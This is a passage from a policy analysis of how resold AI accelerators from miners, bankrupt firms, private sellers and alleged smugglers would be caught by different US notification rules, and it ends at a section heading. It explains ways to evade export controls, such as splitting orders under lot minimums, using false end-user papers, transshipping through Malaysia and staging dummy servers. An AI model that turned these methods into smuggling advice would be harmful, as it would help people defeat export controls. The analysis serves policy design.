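Cryptocurrency miners run the computers that add transactions to a shared ledger. Under the original system, proof of work, the computers compete to find a number that passes a mathematical test, and the winner earns new coins. Bitcoin's test is so simple that manufacturers build chips that do nothing else. Gizmodo's *Major Bitcoin Miner Sells $305 Million Worth of Crypto* explains that these chips can't be used for AI, although the miners' sites and power connections can.

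Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used a different test. A computer had to keep reading from a data file of several gigabytes, so fast memory mattered more than fast arithmetic. Gaming cards have fast memory, so miners bought them in large numbers.

On 15 September 2022 Ethereum changed to proof of stake, which chooses who adds the next transactions from among people who have deposited at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, as security. An ordinary computer can do the work, and a faster GPU doesn't improve the owner's chances. Miners could move their cards to smaller currencies that still used proof of work, but those paid out far less in total. So many miners moved at once that their shares of the rewards shrank until most earned less than they spent on electricity, and many sold their cards.

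Few of those cards were accelerators. An A100 sold for around $10,000 but mined Ethereum only about twice as fast as an RTX 3080, a gaming card with a list price of $699, so a miner had no good reason to buy one unless it also had AI customers. Nvidia did sell a mining card, the CMP 170HX, based on the A100's processor, but gave it only 8 gigabytes of memory and slowed much of the arithmetic that AI software needs.

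Most of the gaming cards also fell below the main export threshold of 4,800 TPP, though the fastest came close. The RTX 3090, among the fastest that miners used, performs about 570 trillion 8-bit operations a second without skipping zeros, so its TPP is 570 × 8 = 4,560, about 5% below the threshold. A notification rule based on that threshold would have required few notices from the Ethereum miners who sold their hardware in 2022. A threshold of 4,500 would have applied to everyone who sold an RTX 3090, unless the rule excluded gaming cards.

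### Listed miners that bought accelerators

Bitcoin miners have since become important buyers of accelerators. Philpot also counts miners among the sellers, but names none that has sold any. He says they may have to choose between buying newer GPUs and leaving the business. So far, most large miners seem to be buying. HIVE, a miner that also rents out computing power, was installing a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s in 2026. Executives of IREN, another miner, claimed in May that there were "virtually no idle GPUs" on the market, according to TheEnergyMag's *IREN Shares Jump 16% as Bitcoin Mining Retreat Fuels AI Expansion* (2026). IREN rents out GPUs, so it benefits if investors believe this claim, but rising rental prices support it.

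The hardware that listed miners sell in quantity is mining machines. TeraWulf disclosed in its annual report for 2024 that it had "sold or otherwise disposed of" 62,970 of them for $23.3 million, at a loss of $17.8 million. That is about $370 a machine, but an unknown number may have gone for scrap. The note on equipment includes no buyers' names or serial numbers. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, which includes the loss but not who has the machines.

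Among American companies, Applied Digital comes closest to a mining business that bought accelerators and then tried to sell them, though it isn't strictly a miner. Data Center Dynamics' *Applied Digital looks to sell cloud business in favor of REIT focus* explains that the company, formerly called Applied Blockchain, houses other companies' mining machines. It also built a business renting out GPUs. In April 2025 its board approved plans for a possible sale of that business, according to Reuters' *Applied Digital misses quarterly revenue estimates*. In its results that July, Applied Digital (2025) classified the business as held for sale, which under accounting rules means management expected to sell it within a year.

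Applied Digital's *Business Segments* (2025), a note from its annual filings, values the GPU business's assets at $374.2 million in May 2024 and $304.5 million a year later. The drop of almost $70 million could come from ordinary depreciation, write-downs or sales, but the totals alone don't show which.

No one can work out the exact number of GPUs from these totals either, and an investigator would need it. Data Center Dynamics reports more than 1,000. At the $30,750 per GPU that Hashrate Index gives for a refurbished H100 server, $304.5 million would buy about 9,900. Some of the money is surely in other assets, but the fleet was probably several times larger than 1,000.

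Applied Digital combined its AI cloud business with Ekso Bionics, a small listed company, to form ChronoScale, so the GPUs did not go to a dealer. Applied Digital kept a stake of about 97%, according to TheEnergyMag's *Applied Digital Completes AI Cloud Spinout Into New Nasdaq Firm ChronoScale*. If a subsidiary owned the GPUs and ChronoScale took over that subsidiary, the GPUs' legal owner did not change.

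The German company Northern Data started as a miner and later bought about 20,000 H100s. It sold its mining business in November 2025 and kept the GPUs. By March 2026 it had roughly 22,000 H100s and H200s, and customers had reserved more than 85% of them, according to TheEnergyMag's *Northern Data Touts 85% GPU Allocation as AI Infrastructure Revenue Jumps* (2026).

Northern Data may still have written down the value of its GPUs. For 2025, it reported an operating loss of €463 million on its continuing business, but a loss of €38 million by an adjusted measure that leaves out depreciation and certain other costs. Depreciation and write-downs of GPUs probably explain much of the €425 million difference, though the preliminary results don't give their share. A write-down changes a GPU's value in the accounts but doesn't move the GPU, so it would trigger no notice under any of the three rules.

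A takeover could give a new owner control of far more accelerators than a resale. Edison's *Taiga Cloud ramps up in Q425*, which Northern Data paid for, forecast that the American video company Rumble would complete its purchase of Northern Data in the second quarter of 2026. At the H100 module's TPP, 22,000 GPUs would total about 348 million, seven times the TPP of Core 4's cluster. BIS would learn of the new parent company only if the rule treated the purchase of a company as a transfer of its chips.

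### Who would file for a company without staff

Even when a failed company has dismissed its engineers, somebody usually has the authority to sign a notice. In Ample's bankruptcy, an outside restructuring officer signed the sale contract for the company. In the bankruptcy of the battery startup Ambri, ElevenFlo reports that the restructuring adviser became the plan administrator, with authority over the remaining assets, and that the secured creditors could appoint a replacement if the adviser resigned. The trustee would file in a Chapter 7 case, and the assignee would file in an assignment. A lender that repossesses and sells servers would file as the seller.

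These people can sign a form, but they may struggle to fill it in. An accelerator reports its serial number when it is running, and by the time an administrator arrives, the servers may be off and the person with the passwords gone. The servers may also be in someone else's building. Applied Digital's GPUs were in four data centers that belonged to other companies, and a landlord who is owed money may be reluctant to help. Administrators often charge by the hour, so collecting the serial numbers would reduce what creditors receive. Requiring owners to keep a current list of serial numbers while they still have staff would be cheaper.

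A private wind-down has no such administrator. Delaware law keeps a dissolved company in existence for three years so that it can settle claims, but the company would probably have no money to pay a fine for failing to report. The rule could make the director who approved the sale personally responsible, or require the buyer to report as well. Requiring the buyer to report seems more reliable, because the buyer still exists.

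Some failed companies don't own the machines they operate. NFN8, a Bitcoin miner that went bankrupt in February 2026, had sold machines to investors and leased them back. The arrangement covered several thousand machines and more than 250 counterparties, according to ElevenFlo. If a neocloud did the same with accelerators, an every-transfer rule would require a notice each time an investor bought some, even though no server moved. After a bankruptcy, hundreds of investors might each owe a notice for a few GPUs.

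### Failed companies and miners under each rule

Most of these are one-off sellers, regardless of how much hardware they sell. The table assumes the accelerators are in the United States, except in the third row, where the lender ships its servers abroad.

| Event | Export-only | Dealer-only | Every-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankrupt neocloud sells to a US dealer | no notice | dealer's purchase, in the stricter version | neocloud's sale, filed by its officer or trustee |
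| Bankrupt neocloud sells to another US neocloud | no notice | no notice | neocloud's sale, filed by its officer or trustee |
| Lender repossesses servers and exports them to a foreign buyer | lender's export | no notice, unless the lender counts as a dealer | lender's sale |
| Assignee sells a failed startup's servers to a US company | no notice | assignee's sale, if it counts as a dealer | transfer to the assignee, then the assignee's sale |
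| Startup sells its servers to a US company and dissolves | no notice | dealer's purchase, if the buyer is a dealer | startup's sale, if anyone files |
| Solvent miner sells old accelerators to a US dealer | no notice | dealer's purchase, in the stricter version | miner's sale |
| Another company buys the miner | no notice | no notice | no notice, unless the rule covers takeovers |

The dealer-only rule would reach many one-off sales by failed companies if dealers had to report purchases, because these companies' servers often go to a dealer. The rule would miss direct sales from one neocloud to another, which may be common for large clusters because the buyer can leave the servers in place and take over the lease.

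Assignees and lenders are hard to classify as dealers or non-dealers. A firm that liquidates companies every month sells property regularly, but it may handle office furniture one week and GPU servers the next. If the rule counted such a firm as a dealer, it would cover many assignments that otherwise leave no public record. Commission brokers are also hard to classify. Chapter11Cases' *NFN8 Group Seeks Court Approval for Bidding Procedures* reports that NFN8 hired a broker for its sale, subject to the court's approval. The broker's name is therefore public in a bankruptcy, unlike in a private deal, even if a dealer-only rule doesn't cover the broker.

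An every-transfer rule would cover the most sales, and the bankruptcy court could help enforce it by refusing to approve a sale until the seller had attached the serial numbers. Creditors might object to the delay, but a court sale already takes time. Poolin filed for bankruptcy on 22 July, and the court scheduled its sale hearing for 29 September. If Poolin had been selling accelerators, BIS would have had almost ten weeks to inspect them. It would have had much less time to check the buyer, since The Block reported the winning bid only six days before the hearing.

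## Individuals selling single cards and boards

A person who sells one A100 usually leaves only an advertisement, some messages and a payment, whereas a bankrupt company leaves court papers. exIT Technologies' *Buy Used A100 80G For less* advises owners of enterprise equipment or large quantities to use a disposal firm, and points other sellers to eBay, Reddit or Facebook Marketplace. Because an A100 is enterprise equipment, this advice would send its owner to a disposal firm, but an owner who sells directly doesn't have to share the price with a dealer.

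### Documented offers

| Hardware | Offered on | Asking price | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One A100 card, 40 GB | ServeTheHome forum | $4,500, including shipping | April 2025 | IntuitionLabs |
| Three unused H100 SXM modules | Reddit | $18,000 each | December 2025 | IntuitionLabs |
| Baseboard with eight A100s | eBay | about $14,500 | by early 2026 | Philpot |
| V100S cards, 32 GB | Reddit | $800 each, or $750 for four or more | August 2026 | IntuitionLabs |

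It is unclear whether any of the hardware sold. The V100S is a faster version of the V100.

The best-documented completed sale took place in Germany. Tom's Hardware's *Dev gambles on 'obviously fake' $8K Grace Hopper system* describes how developer David Noel Ng found a Reddit advertisement for a machine with two H100s, each on a board with an Nvidia processor, for €10,000. He estimated that the H100s were worth €30,000 to €40,000 each. Tom's Hardware reports that he offered €7,000, while a discussion of the purchase on the forum Hacker News gives the price as about €7,500 in cash. Ng bought the machine before memory prices jumped in late 2025, and its memory alone has since become worth more than he paid.

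The hardware was cheap because someone had converted it from liquid to air cooling, it didn't fit a rack, and it needed a 48-volt power supply. A Hacker News commenter who appears to be the seller says his company builds desktops from servers it buys from manufacturers. The seller was a dealer, although the Reddit post, the farmhouse and the cash made the sale look private.

### Where the hardware comes from

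Some people find accelerators in equipment they bought for another purpose. Another Hacker News commenter paid €1,400 on eBay for a used Supermicro server from a warehouse that resells IT equipment. The seller said he hadn't checked what was inside. The buyer found a V100S under the plastic air duct and resold it on eBay for €1,600. The story is unverified, but the same thing could happen with an A100. Dealers can't report chips they don't know they have, so a rule covering only dealers would need to make them open the servers they sell.

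Other hardware is left over from projects that ended or shrank. IntuitionLabs reports that the three H100 modules were new in their boxes and still under the manufacturer's warranty. They may have been spares, since three modules don't fill a baseboard. In May 2024 a seller in Bertram, Texas, had a stock of A100 modules made for self-driving cars, still sealed in their original bags, according to a saved copy of eBay's *NVIDIA DRIVE A100 AUTOMOTIVE SXM2 GPU*. These may be surplus from a vehicle programme, but the seller doesn't explain where he got them.

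Some individuals probably also get cards from their employers. A university laboratory that retires a workstation may let a researcher buy it or take it home, probably without an invoice. None of the sellers described here mentions getting a card this way.

### Why modules are awkward at home

A PCIe card can run in a desktop computer if the owner adds a fan. SXM modules are harder to use because they need a matching baseboard and a server's power supply and airflow. According to TechPowerUp, an H100 module draws up to 700 watts and an A100 module up to 400.

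A baseboard with eight A100s therefore needs 3,200 watts for the accelerators alone, and one with eight H100s needs 5,600. An ordinary American household circuit supplies at most 1,800 watts (15 amps at 120 volts). Supermicro's *GPU SuperServer SYS-420GP-TNAR* describes a 90-centimetre-deep server for the A100 baseboard, with four 2,200-watt power supplies and four heavy-duty fans. Someone who pays $14,500 for the baseboard still has to find a server like this without GPUs, or build one.

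Hobbyists have solved these problems mainly for the V100. *I Put a Datacenter GPU in My Gaming PC for £200* (Molnar, 2026) describes running a V100 module on an adapter board beside a gaming card. Together they could run an AI model with 27 billion parameters. In *Solebox*, bbenchoff used a similar adapter with a V100 module bought on eBay for about $300. An anonymous guide, *V100MAXXING*, explains how to run four V100s in an old Gigabyte server with second-hand power supplies and connector boards made for crypto miners. It reports that one GPU stopped responding when the machine had a single 1,200-watt supply. It also warns Americans that the machine can trip a 15-amp breaker on a hot day, even with its power limited.

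V100s fall below the export threshold, so most of these hobbyists would have nothing to report under a rule that used that threshold. Among private buyers, the rule would most affect those who want an A100 card that fits a desktop.

People who already own suitable servers can use loose modules, but have little reason to buy them one at a time. A buyer could fill an empty baseboard, such as the one in IT Creations' *NVIDIA HGX A100 8X GPU BASEBOARD*, with eight modules from eight sellers. At the $2,500 each that a Reddit commenter quoted, the modules would cost $20,000, while Philpot found a baseboard with all eight installed for $14,500. An owner with a few loose modules may do better to sell them to a dealer. ServerPartDeals, for example, buys baseboards and servers with some of their GPUs removed.

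### What record a private sale leaves

An eBay sale leaves the most information. eBay has both people's accounts, their messages, the price, the listing's item number and usually a delivery address. Serial numbers appear only if the seller types them in or photographs the label. The eBay listing *New Gigabyte 4U HPC AI 10x Nvidia GPUS SERVER Xeon Gold* offers a GPU server from a seller in San Jose, California, for $3,999 with free local pickup. If the buyer collects it, eBay has no delivery address.

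A sale on Reddit or a forum leaves a public post under a username, perhaps some private messages, and a record at whatever payment company the buyer and seller used. The tax authorities may not hear of it. Federal law requires American payment companies to report a seller's receipts only if they exceed $20,000 and come from more than 200 transactions in a year, though some states set lower limits. The person selling three H100s would have received $54,000 in at most three payments, too few to require a federal report.

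A cash sale may leave no record of what was sold except the advertisement. The buyer's bank records the withdrawal but not what the money bought. If Ng's seller wrote no invoice, the best evidence that the two H100s were sold is Ng's blog post.

Dealers who sell the same hardware in small quantities tend to be more careful. One American dealer with 96 A100 modules in stock forbids sale or transfer to China, Hong Kong or Macau in an export notice on its listing, *NVIDIA A100 SXM4 80GB AI GPU With Heatsink*. AnafraShop tells buyers in its listing, *NVIDIA DELTA HGX GPU Baseboard, 8 A100 80GB SXM4*, that they must document the end customer. A hobbyist who buys one of these modules and resells it a year later is unlikely to pass on either condition.

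### How many such sales there are

None of the dealers, hobbyists and price surveys cited here estimates how many accelerators individuals sell. The eBay listing for the automotive A100s gives a rare partial count, with 13 sold and seven still available. The seller listed at least 20 identical modules and offered a 90-day guarantee, so he may well have been a small dealer.

Anyone can make a rough count of the cards sold on eBay. Big Data Supply's *Selling AI GPUs* explains that the site's "Sold listings" filter shows completed deals, but recommends removing empty boxes, broken cards and bundles from the results. It also warns of fake offers from new accounts, so the number of cards on offer is a poor guide to the number sold. eBay could count its sales far more accurately from its own records, but these would not include sales made on Reddit or in cash.

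### Do single sales matter?

The case for ignoring these sales is that large AI projects need thousands of accelerators in one place. Philpot mentions that Meta used 16,384 H100s to train its largest Llama 3 model. Measured by TPP, that equals about 52,000 A100s, or 6,500 baseboards, and one private sale supplies a tiny fraction of that.

A patient buyer can collect many small lots, but would probably struggle to match the 9,600 A100s that Core 4 offered on eBay. Those would fill 1,200 baseboards, which would cost $17.4 million at $14,500 each. That is less than a third of Core 4's asking price, though Core 4's price included complete servers. Even at ten baseboards a week, buying them would take more than two years, and steady buying would push up prices. Private owners probably don't have 1,200 baseboards to sell.

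The collector would also get a mix of memory sizes and conditions, with no warranties. Meta lost 148 GPUs, or about one in 111, to failures during its 54-day training run. If used A100s failed at the same rate, a cluster of 9,600 would lose about 87 in the same period. A collector could get the same number of chips faster from 100 dealers with 96 modules each. Private sellers are therefore a poor source for a cluster as large as Core 4's.

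Smaller targets are much easier to reach:

| Target | A100 baseboards needed | Cost at $14,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| More than 16 H100 modules, where monitoring would begin under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | 7 | $101,500 |
| More than 12 million TPP, the November rule's limit for foreign data centers with Chinese customers | 301 | about $4.4 million |
| Core 4's cluster | 1,200 | $17.4 million |

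One person with a credit line could buy seven baseboards in a few months. Private sales could therefore supply a small laboratory, or a smuggler who resells servers one at a time, but not a company training the most advanced models. Whether private sales matter depends on which of these buyers a government is trying to stop. They also affect the tracing of chips from larger sales, because one unrecorded sale can leave a gap in a chip's ownership record.

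### Private sales under each rule

| Sale | Export-only | Dealer-only | Every-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US owner sells one A100 card to a US hobbyist | no notice | no notice | seller's notice |
| US owner sells a baseboard to a US dealer | no notice | dealer's purchase, in the stricter version | seller's notice |
| US owner mails one A100 to a foreign buyer | seller's export | no notice | seller's notice |
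| US owner sells one A100 to a US buyer who takes it abroad | buyer's export | no notice | seller's notice |
| German reseller sells a machine with two H100s for cash | reseller's sale | reseller's sale | reseller's sale |

Under an export-only rule, a buyer who flies out of the country with an A100 in a suitcase would have to report the export himself. A rule covering every transfer would give BIS the buyer's name from the earlier sale, but only if the seller had asked for it. Someone who sells a card to a stranger for cash may know only a first name. The rule would therefore have to require private sellers to check identification. Many sellers would resent that requirement, and even more would never hear about it.

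BIS could instead put the duty on eBay, which already knows who both parties are and could refuse to list certain models without a serial number. As with commission brokers, the rule would have to name marketplaces explicitly. Some sellers, including those with the most to hide, would move to Reddit or forums to avoid the extra step.

### What a minimum lot size would change

The table gives the number of notices sellers would file under a rule covering every transfer, and under versions covering only sales of at least eight or 16 accelerators.

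| Sales | No minimum | At least 8 | At least 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A100 card | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One baseboard with eight A100s | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 96 modules in one lot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same 96 modules in lots of seven or fewer | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,200 baseboards from 1,200 owners | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |

BIS would be notified of the sale of a single baseboard if the minimum were eight GPUs, but not if it were 16. With a minimum of 16, someone could buy the equivalent of Core 4's whole cluster without any seller having to notify BIS. Under either minimum, a dealer could avoid reporting by splitting a large order.

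US law requires a business that receives more than $10,000 in cash to report it and identify the customer, but exempts private individuals selling their own belongings. The law adds related payments together, so splitting a payment doesn't avoid the report. A rule for accelerators could likewise add up all sales between the same two parties in a year.

That still wouldn't reveal a buyer who collects from many owners unless he had to report once his purchases from all sellers reached 16 accelerators in a year. Someone buying baseboards would have to report at the second one, and a hobbyist with a single card wouldn't have to report at all. A smuggler would ignore the duty or spread the purchases among friends, but BIS could charge him with breaking the rule even if it couldn't prove the smuggling.

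Counting chips is a crude way to set the minimum. A minimum of eight chips would exempt the $54,000 lot of three H100 modules, which have a combined TPP of about 47,500, but cover the $14,500 baseboard of eight A100s, which have about 39,900. A minimum of 30,000 TPP would cover both and still exempt anyone selling up to six A100s.

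## Small American trading firms charged with smuggling

Federal prosecutors have charged small trading companies based in the United States with sending accelerators to China. These dealers left records including purchase orders, packing lists, export filings and bank transfers, while a hobbyist who sells one A100 for cash leaves almost none. Because the dealers were in the United States and already filed documents with the government, a notification rule could reach them more easily than most sellers. But prosecutors allege that some of those documents were false, and the dealers could have filed false notices as well.

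Most of the allegations have not yet gone to trial. A criminal complaint is an investigator's sworn statement, which a judge accepts as grounds for a charge. An indictment comes from a grand jury, which normally hears only the prosecution. Neither establishes guilt, and a guilty plea establishes it only for the person who enters it.

### ALX Solutions

In August 2025 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Chuan Geng of Pasadena and Shiwei Yang of El Monte, both Chinese citizens aged 28, with violating the Export Control Reform Act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, they used their El Monte company, ALX Solutions, to export AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China without a licence between October 2022 and July 2025. The company was founded shortly after the Commerce Department began requiring licences for those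 chips.

The stated destinations were Singapore and Malaysia. Export records showed at least 21 shipments to shipping companies and freight forwarders there, which move other people's goods and have little use for GPUs themselves. None of them had paid ALX. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Prosecutors also allege that ALX falsely labelled a December 2024 shipment of GPUs that needed a licence for export to China, and that the defendants' phones held messages about sending chips to China through Malaysia.

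When prosecutors announced the arrests, they did not name the chip but quoted a description of it as the "most powerful GPU chip on the market". It was designed for AI, so it was an accelerator and not a gaming card. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for locating chips by radio, identifies the GPUs as Nvidia's.

At the first hearing a judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond, and neither defendant entered a plea. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China. This may be one of the two defendants, since the same US Attorney's office announced both cases and the offences are similar, but the connection is unconfirmed. Even if it is one of them, the sentence would not resolve the case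 against the other.

### Earthmade Computer

Greg Lui owns Earthmade Computer in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) calls it a solution provider, the trade's term for a company that sells and sets up hardware for businesses. A grand jury indicted Lui on 29 September 2026, and federal agents arrested him two days later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) lists three charges: conspiracy to violate export controls, outbound smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money.

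Prosecutors allege that Lui sent more than $300 million of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. The stated destinations were countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, to which exports needed no licence at the time. According to the indictment, Lui and his partners gave American manufacturers false documents about who would use the servers, then had the machines sent on from those countries to China.

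The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) mentions A100s and H100s among the chips. Rajaraman and colleagues add two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090. The RTX 5090 is puzzling because it went on sale only after the alleged scheme had ended.

It is also unclear who received the servers. FBI official Roman Rozhavsky said Lui sold the technology to the Chinese government. But the one deal prosecutors describe in detail ended with a "China-based buyer", which could be a private company.

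Townhall's *San Gabriel Valley Tech Executive Arrested on Charges of Smuggling $300 Million* (2026), which largely reproduces the department's account, gives the steps of that deal:

- In January 2024 Lui told a partner by email that a Malaysian transshipment company wanted 70 servers with restricted GPUs. He attached a compliance form indicating that the company knew the American export laws.
- Later that month he ordered 27 of the servers from an American manufacturer for about $7,614,000.
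- The servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list correctly described them as containing controlled GPUs.
- In March a partner told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to a buyer in China.

The order works out to $282,000 per server. The Los Angeles Times identifies the chips as H100s, so if each server had the usual eight, the order contained 216 GPUs at $35,250 each. That is within Philpot's price range for a new H100, although his prices start a few months later. The order accounts for less than 3% of the $300 million, and much less is public about the rest.

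The stated price, quantity and contents of this shipment seem to have been correct, but the servers' stated final destination was allegedly false. In the ALX case, prosecutors allege that both the label on the goods and the stated destination were false.

Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies. The money came from the country on the paperwork, so a check for payments from China, which exposed ALX, might have found nothing. A better clue was that the payers were shipping companies, which rarely need AI servers.

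Lui appeared in court on the day of his arrest. All three charges are still allegations, and he had no lawyer on record when the Los Angeles Times reported the arrest.

### Similar firms

Hao Global, a small trading firm in Houston, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case over at least $160 million of H100 and H200 GPUs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Investigators in the wider operation seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. The guilty pleas make it more plausible that other small firms also smuggled GPUs, but they don't prove anything about Lui.

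A Florida case involves a sale within the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that an Alabama electronics company supplied Nvidia GPUs to a group that used a Tampa company, Janford Realtor, as a front for buying and exporting them. Despite its name, Janford was never involved in a property deal. The first two of the four alleged exports together contained 400 A100s.

### The Super Micro case

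In March 2026 prosecutors also charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a large Californian server maker, with conspiring to send servers with H100, H200 and B200 chips to China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* identifies them as Yih-Shyan Liaw, the company's co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The company is not a defendant.

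The sums are far larger than Earthmade's. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, an intermediary company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and false documents named it as their end user. The department says at least $510 million of servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, though news reports often give the whole $2.5 billion as the amount diverted.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that Liaw has not pleaded guilty and that Chang is a fugitive.

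Lui allegedly deceived manufacturers from outside, but in the Super Micro case, prosecutors say two of the alleged conspirators worked at the company, in positions where they could vouch for a customer. A large manufacturer has lawyers, a compliance department and more to lose than a small trading firm, so its notices would usually be more reliable. But they would still include a false customer's name if the people handling the account supplied it.

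### New hardware, sold again

Earthmade ordered from manufacturers, so its servers were almost certainly new. The Super Micro servers also seem to have been new, since the intermediary bought them from their maker. Prosecutors haven't said whether ALX's GPUs were new or used. The chip was described as the most powerful on the market, which suggests recent stock, but a small dealer can buy from many sources. The Florida case is harder to judge because the A100 was more than three years old when that scheme allegedly began in September 2023, and both new and used ones were on sale.

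These are therefore mostly cases about the first sales of new hardware, so we can learn little from them about how many retired accelerators leave the country illegally. They still involve resale, because Earthmade bought servers from a manufacturer and sold them to someone else. A rule limited to used accelerators would miss that second sale, as with the surplus B300s. Chips exported this way may also reach dealers inside China, who sell them alongside used ones.

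### The problem of false notices

A smuggler who gives a manufacturer a false end-user statement will probably give BIS a false notice too. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate document checks as low in effectiveness because companies can forge papers or hide their owners behind other companies. On their own, the checks work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. They also consider it infeasible to trace every chip through its documents, so they suggest tracing a random sample.

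One failed order shows that checking a buyer can reveal problems that signed documents do not. In October 2023 a man acting for a Thai company ordered 750 servers from a California hardware firm for about $170 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, 600 of them contained controlled chips. Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* (2026) reports that he signed certifications that the equipment was not intended for China and paid more than $20 million towards the order. But the chip maker could not verify a legitimate user in Thailand, and the sale fell through. Nvidia and Super Micro alerted law enforcement, according to the criminal complaint, as reported by The Daily Signal. Prosecutors charged three men in March 2026, and those charges are also unproven.

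Employees at the companies stopped the sale by trying to confirm the claims in the signed certifications. If BIS received thousands of notices and checked none, the rule would add paperwork for honest dealers and do little to deter dishonest ones. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, though the administration has requested $450 million for it for fiscal year 2027. They propose that accredited private auditors do some of the checking and that software review the documents. Software could easily flag a shipping company that reports buying 70 AI servers, but a person would still have to call Kuala Lumpur to check the claim.

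False documents can still be useful to investigators. ALX's export records listed recipients in Singapore and Malaysia, and investigators could compare those names with the companies that had actually paid. Without the filings, they would have had payments from China but no official claim that the payments contradicted. However, Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in both Los Angeles cases investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. They have a reason to stress the delay because they are proposing a hardware alternative, but Earthmade's last reported payment from the Malaysian companies did come two years before Lui's arrest.

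### What a notice could still add

A notification rule could improve on the existing paperwork by putting a named person on record with BIS, requiring serial numbers, and making failure to notify an offence.

The export declaration already names the exporter, but in the Earthmade case the allegedly false documents about the end users went to manufacturers, which have an interest in making the sale. A notice would send the same claim to BIS, which can compare it with other companies' filings and with what foreign governments know. According to prosecutors, a Malaysian official learned in March 2024 that the 27 servers had gone to China. If that official's government and BIS had exchanged records, BIS could have found within weeks that this contradicted the claim about the end users.

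Avellar and Grunewald note that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are on site only if they have a record of which chips should be there. Licence applications and export filings show how much a customer has received over time, but not what it has now. With a notice, BIS could have sent an inspector to Kuala Lumpur with the serial numbers of 216 H100s. By March 2024, if the allegations are true, the inspector would have found none of them. Their absence would have been a strong lead about two and a half years before the indictment.

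A list doesn't help if the inspector accepts whatever equipment is in the racks. According to the Super Micro indictment, conspirators set up dummy servers in December 2025 to deceive a Commerce Department officer after the real ones had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works and to look for label tampering. A serial number read from a running accelerator is also harder to fake than one on a sticker.

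A notification rule would make it an offence to fail to report a domestic sale. The new offence would matter least for exports made with false filings, because Lui already faces up to 20 years on each conspiracy count and 10 years for smuggling, and federal law also punishes knowingly false export filings. Proving that a dealer sold 400 A100s and reported none would be much simpler than proving, from emails and phone messages, that the dealer knew the chips were going to China.

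Under the November 2026 rule, a shipment like Earthmade's would now normally need a licence, so a notice would add less than before. But the licence application could also be false, and it would not cover the manufacturer's sale to Earthmade.

### The cases under each rule

The table assumes that the companies obey the rule, which the accused ones might well not have done.

| Transfer, as alleged | Export-only | Dealer-only | Every-transfer |
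|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturer sells 27 servers to Earthmade | no notice | manufacturer's sale, and Earthmade's purchase in the stricter version | manufacturer's sale |
| Earthmade sells them to a Malaysian company | Earthmade's export | Earthmade's sale | Earthmade's sale |
| Malaysian company sells them to a buyer in China | Malaysian company's reexport | Malaysian company's sale, if it is a dealer | Malaysian company's sale |
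| ALX ships GPUs to Singapore or Malaysia for a Chinese buyer | ALX's export | ALX's sale | ALX's sale |
| Alabama company sells A100s to Janford Realtor | no notice | Alabama company's sale | Alabama company's sale |
| Janford exports them | Janford's export | Janford's sale, if it counts as a dealer | Janford's sale |
| Server maker sells to the intermediary in the Super Micro case | server maker's export | server maker's sale | server maker's sale |

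ALX and Earthmade would have owed notices under all three rules, because both were dealers and both exported. The rules differ in who else would have reported. Under an export-only rule, nearly all the information about Earthmade's servers would have come from Earthmade. The Malaysian company would also have owed a notice for sending them to China, but a company making an illegal shipment has no reason to file one, and BIS would struggle to punish it.

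A dealer-only rule would add a notice from the manufacturer, which had no evident reason to lie about selling to Earthmade. BIS could have added up the notices, seen a small private company buying servers worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and asked who the customers were while the purchases were still going on. Large purchases alone aren't suspicious, since a small dealer may have one big customer, but in Earthmade's case the answer should have included the name of a data center that BIS could visit.

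If dealers also had to report purchases, BIS could compare what a company bought with what it sold. Suppose the Alabama company reported buying 400 A100s and then reported no sales. One visit would show whether the chips were still in its warehouse or it had broken the rule. A truthful sales report would list a realtor as the buyer of 400 accelerators. Prosecutors allege that the company's owner was part of the conspiracy, so he might have invented a more convincing buyer. But that buyer would have had to seem genuine after a phone call, and the serial numbers would still have linked the chips to him if they surfaced in China.

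An every-transfer rule would add little in these cases, because the sellers inside the United States were manufacturers and dealers, which a dealer-only rule already covers. The exception is Janford, which could have claimed to be a property company, not a dealer. Its supplier's notice would have identified it anyway, and a dealer-only rule could treat anyone who buys accelerators to resell them as a dealer.

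## Dealers in China selling used and smuggled accelerators

US prosecutors have described in detail how servers went from Los Angeles to Malaysia, but have said little about who sold them inside China. Reporters have learned more from the dealers, who advertise openly because Chinese law lets them trade the chips. US export law forbids most of this trade, but BIS has few ways to enforce the law against a dealer in Shenzhen.

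### A billion dollars of new chips

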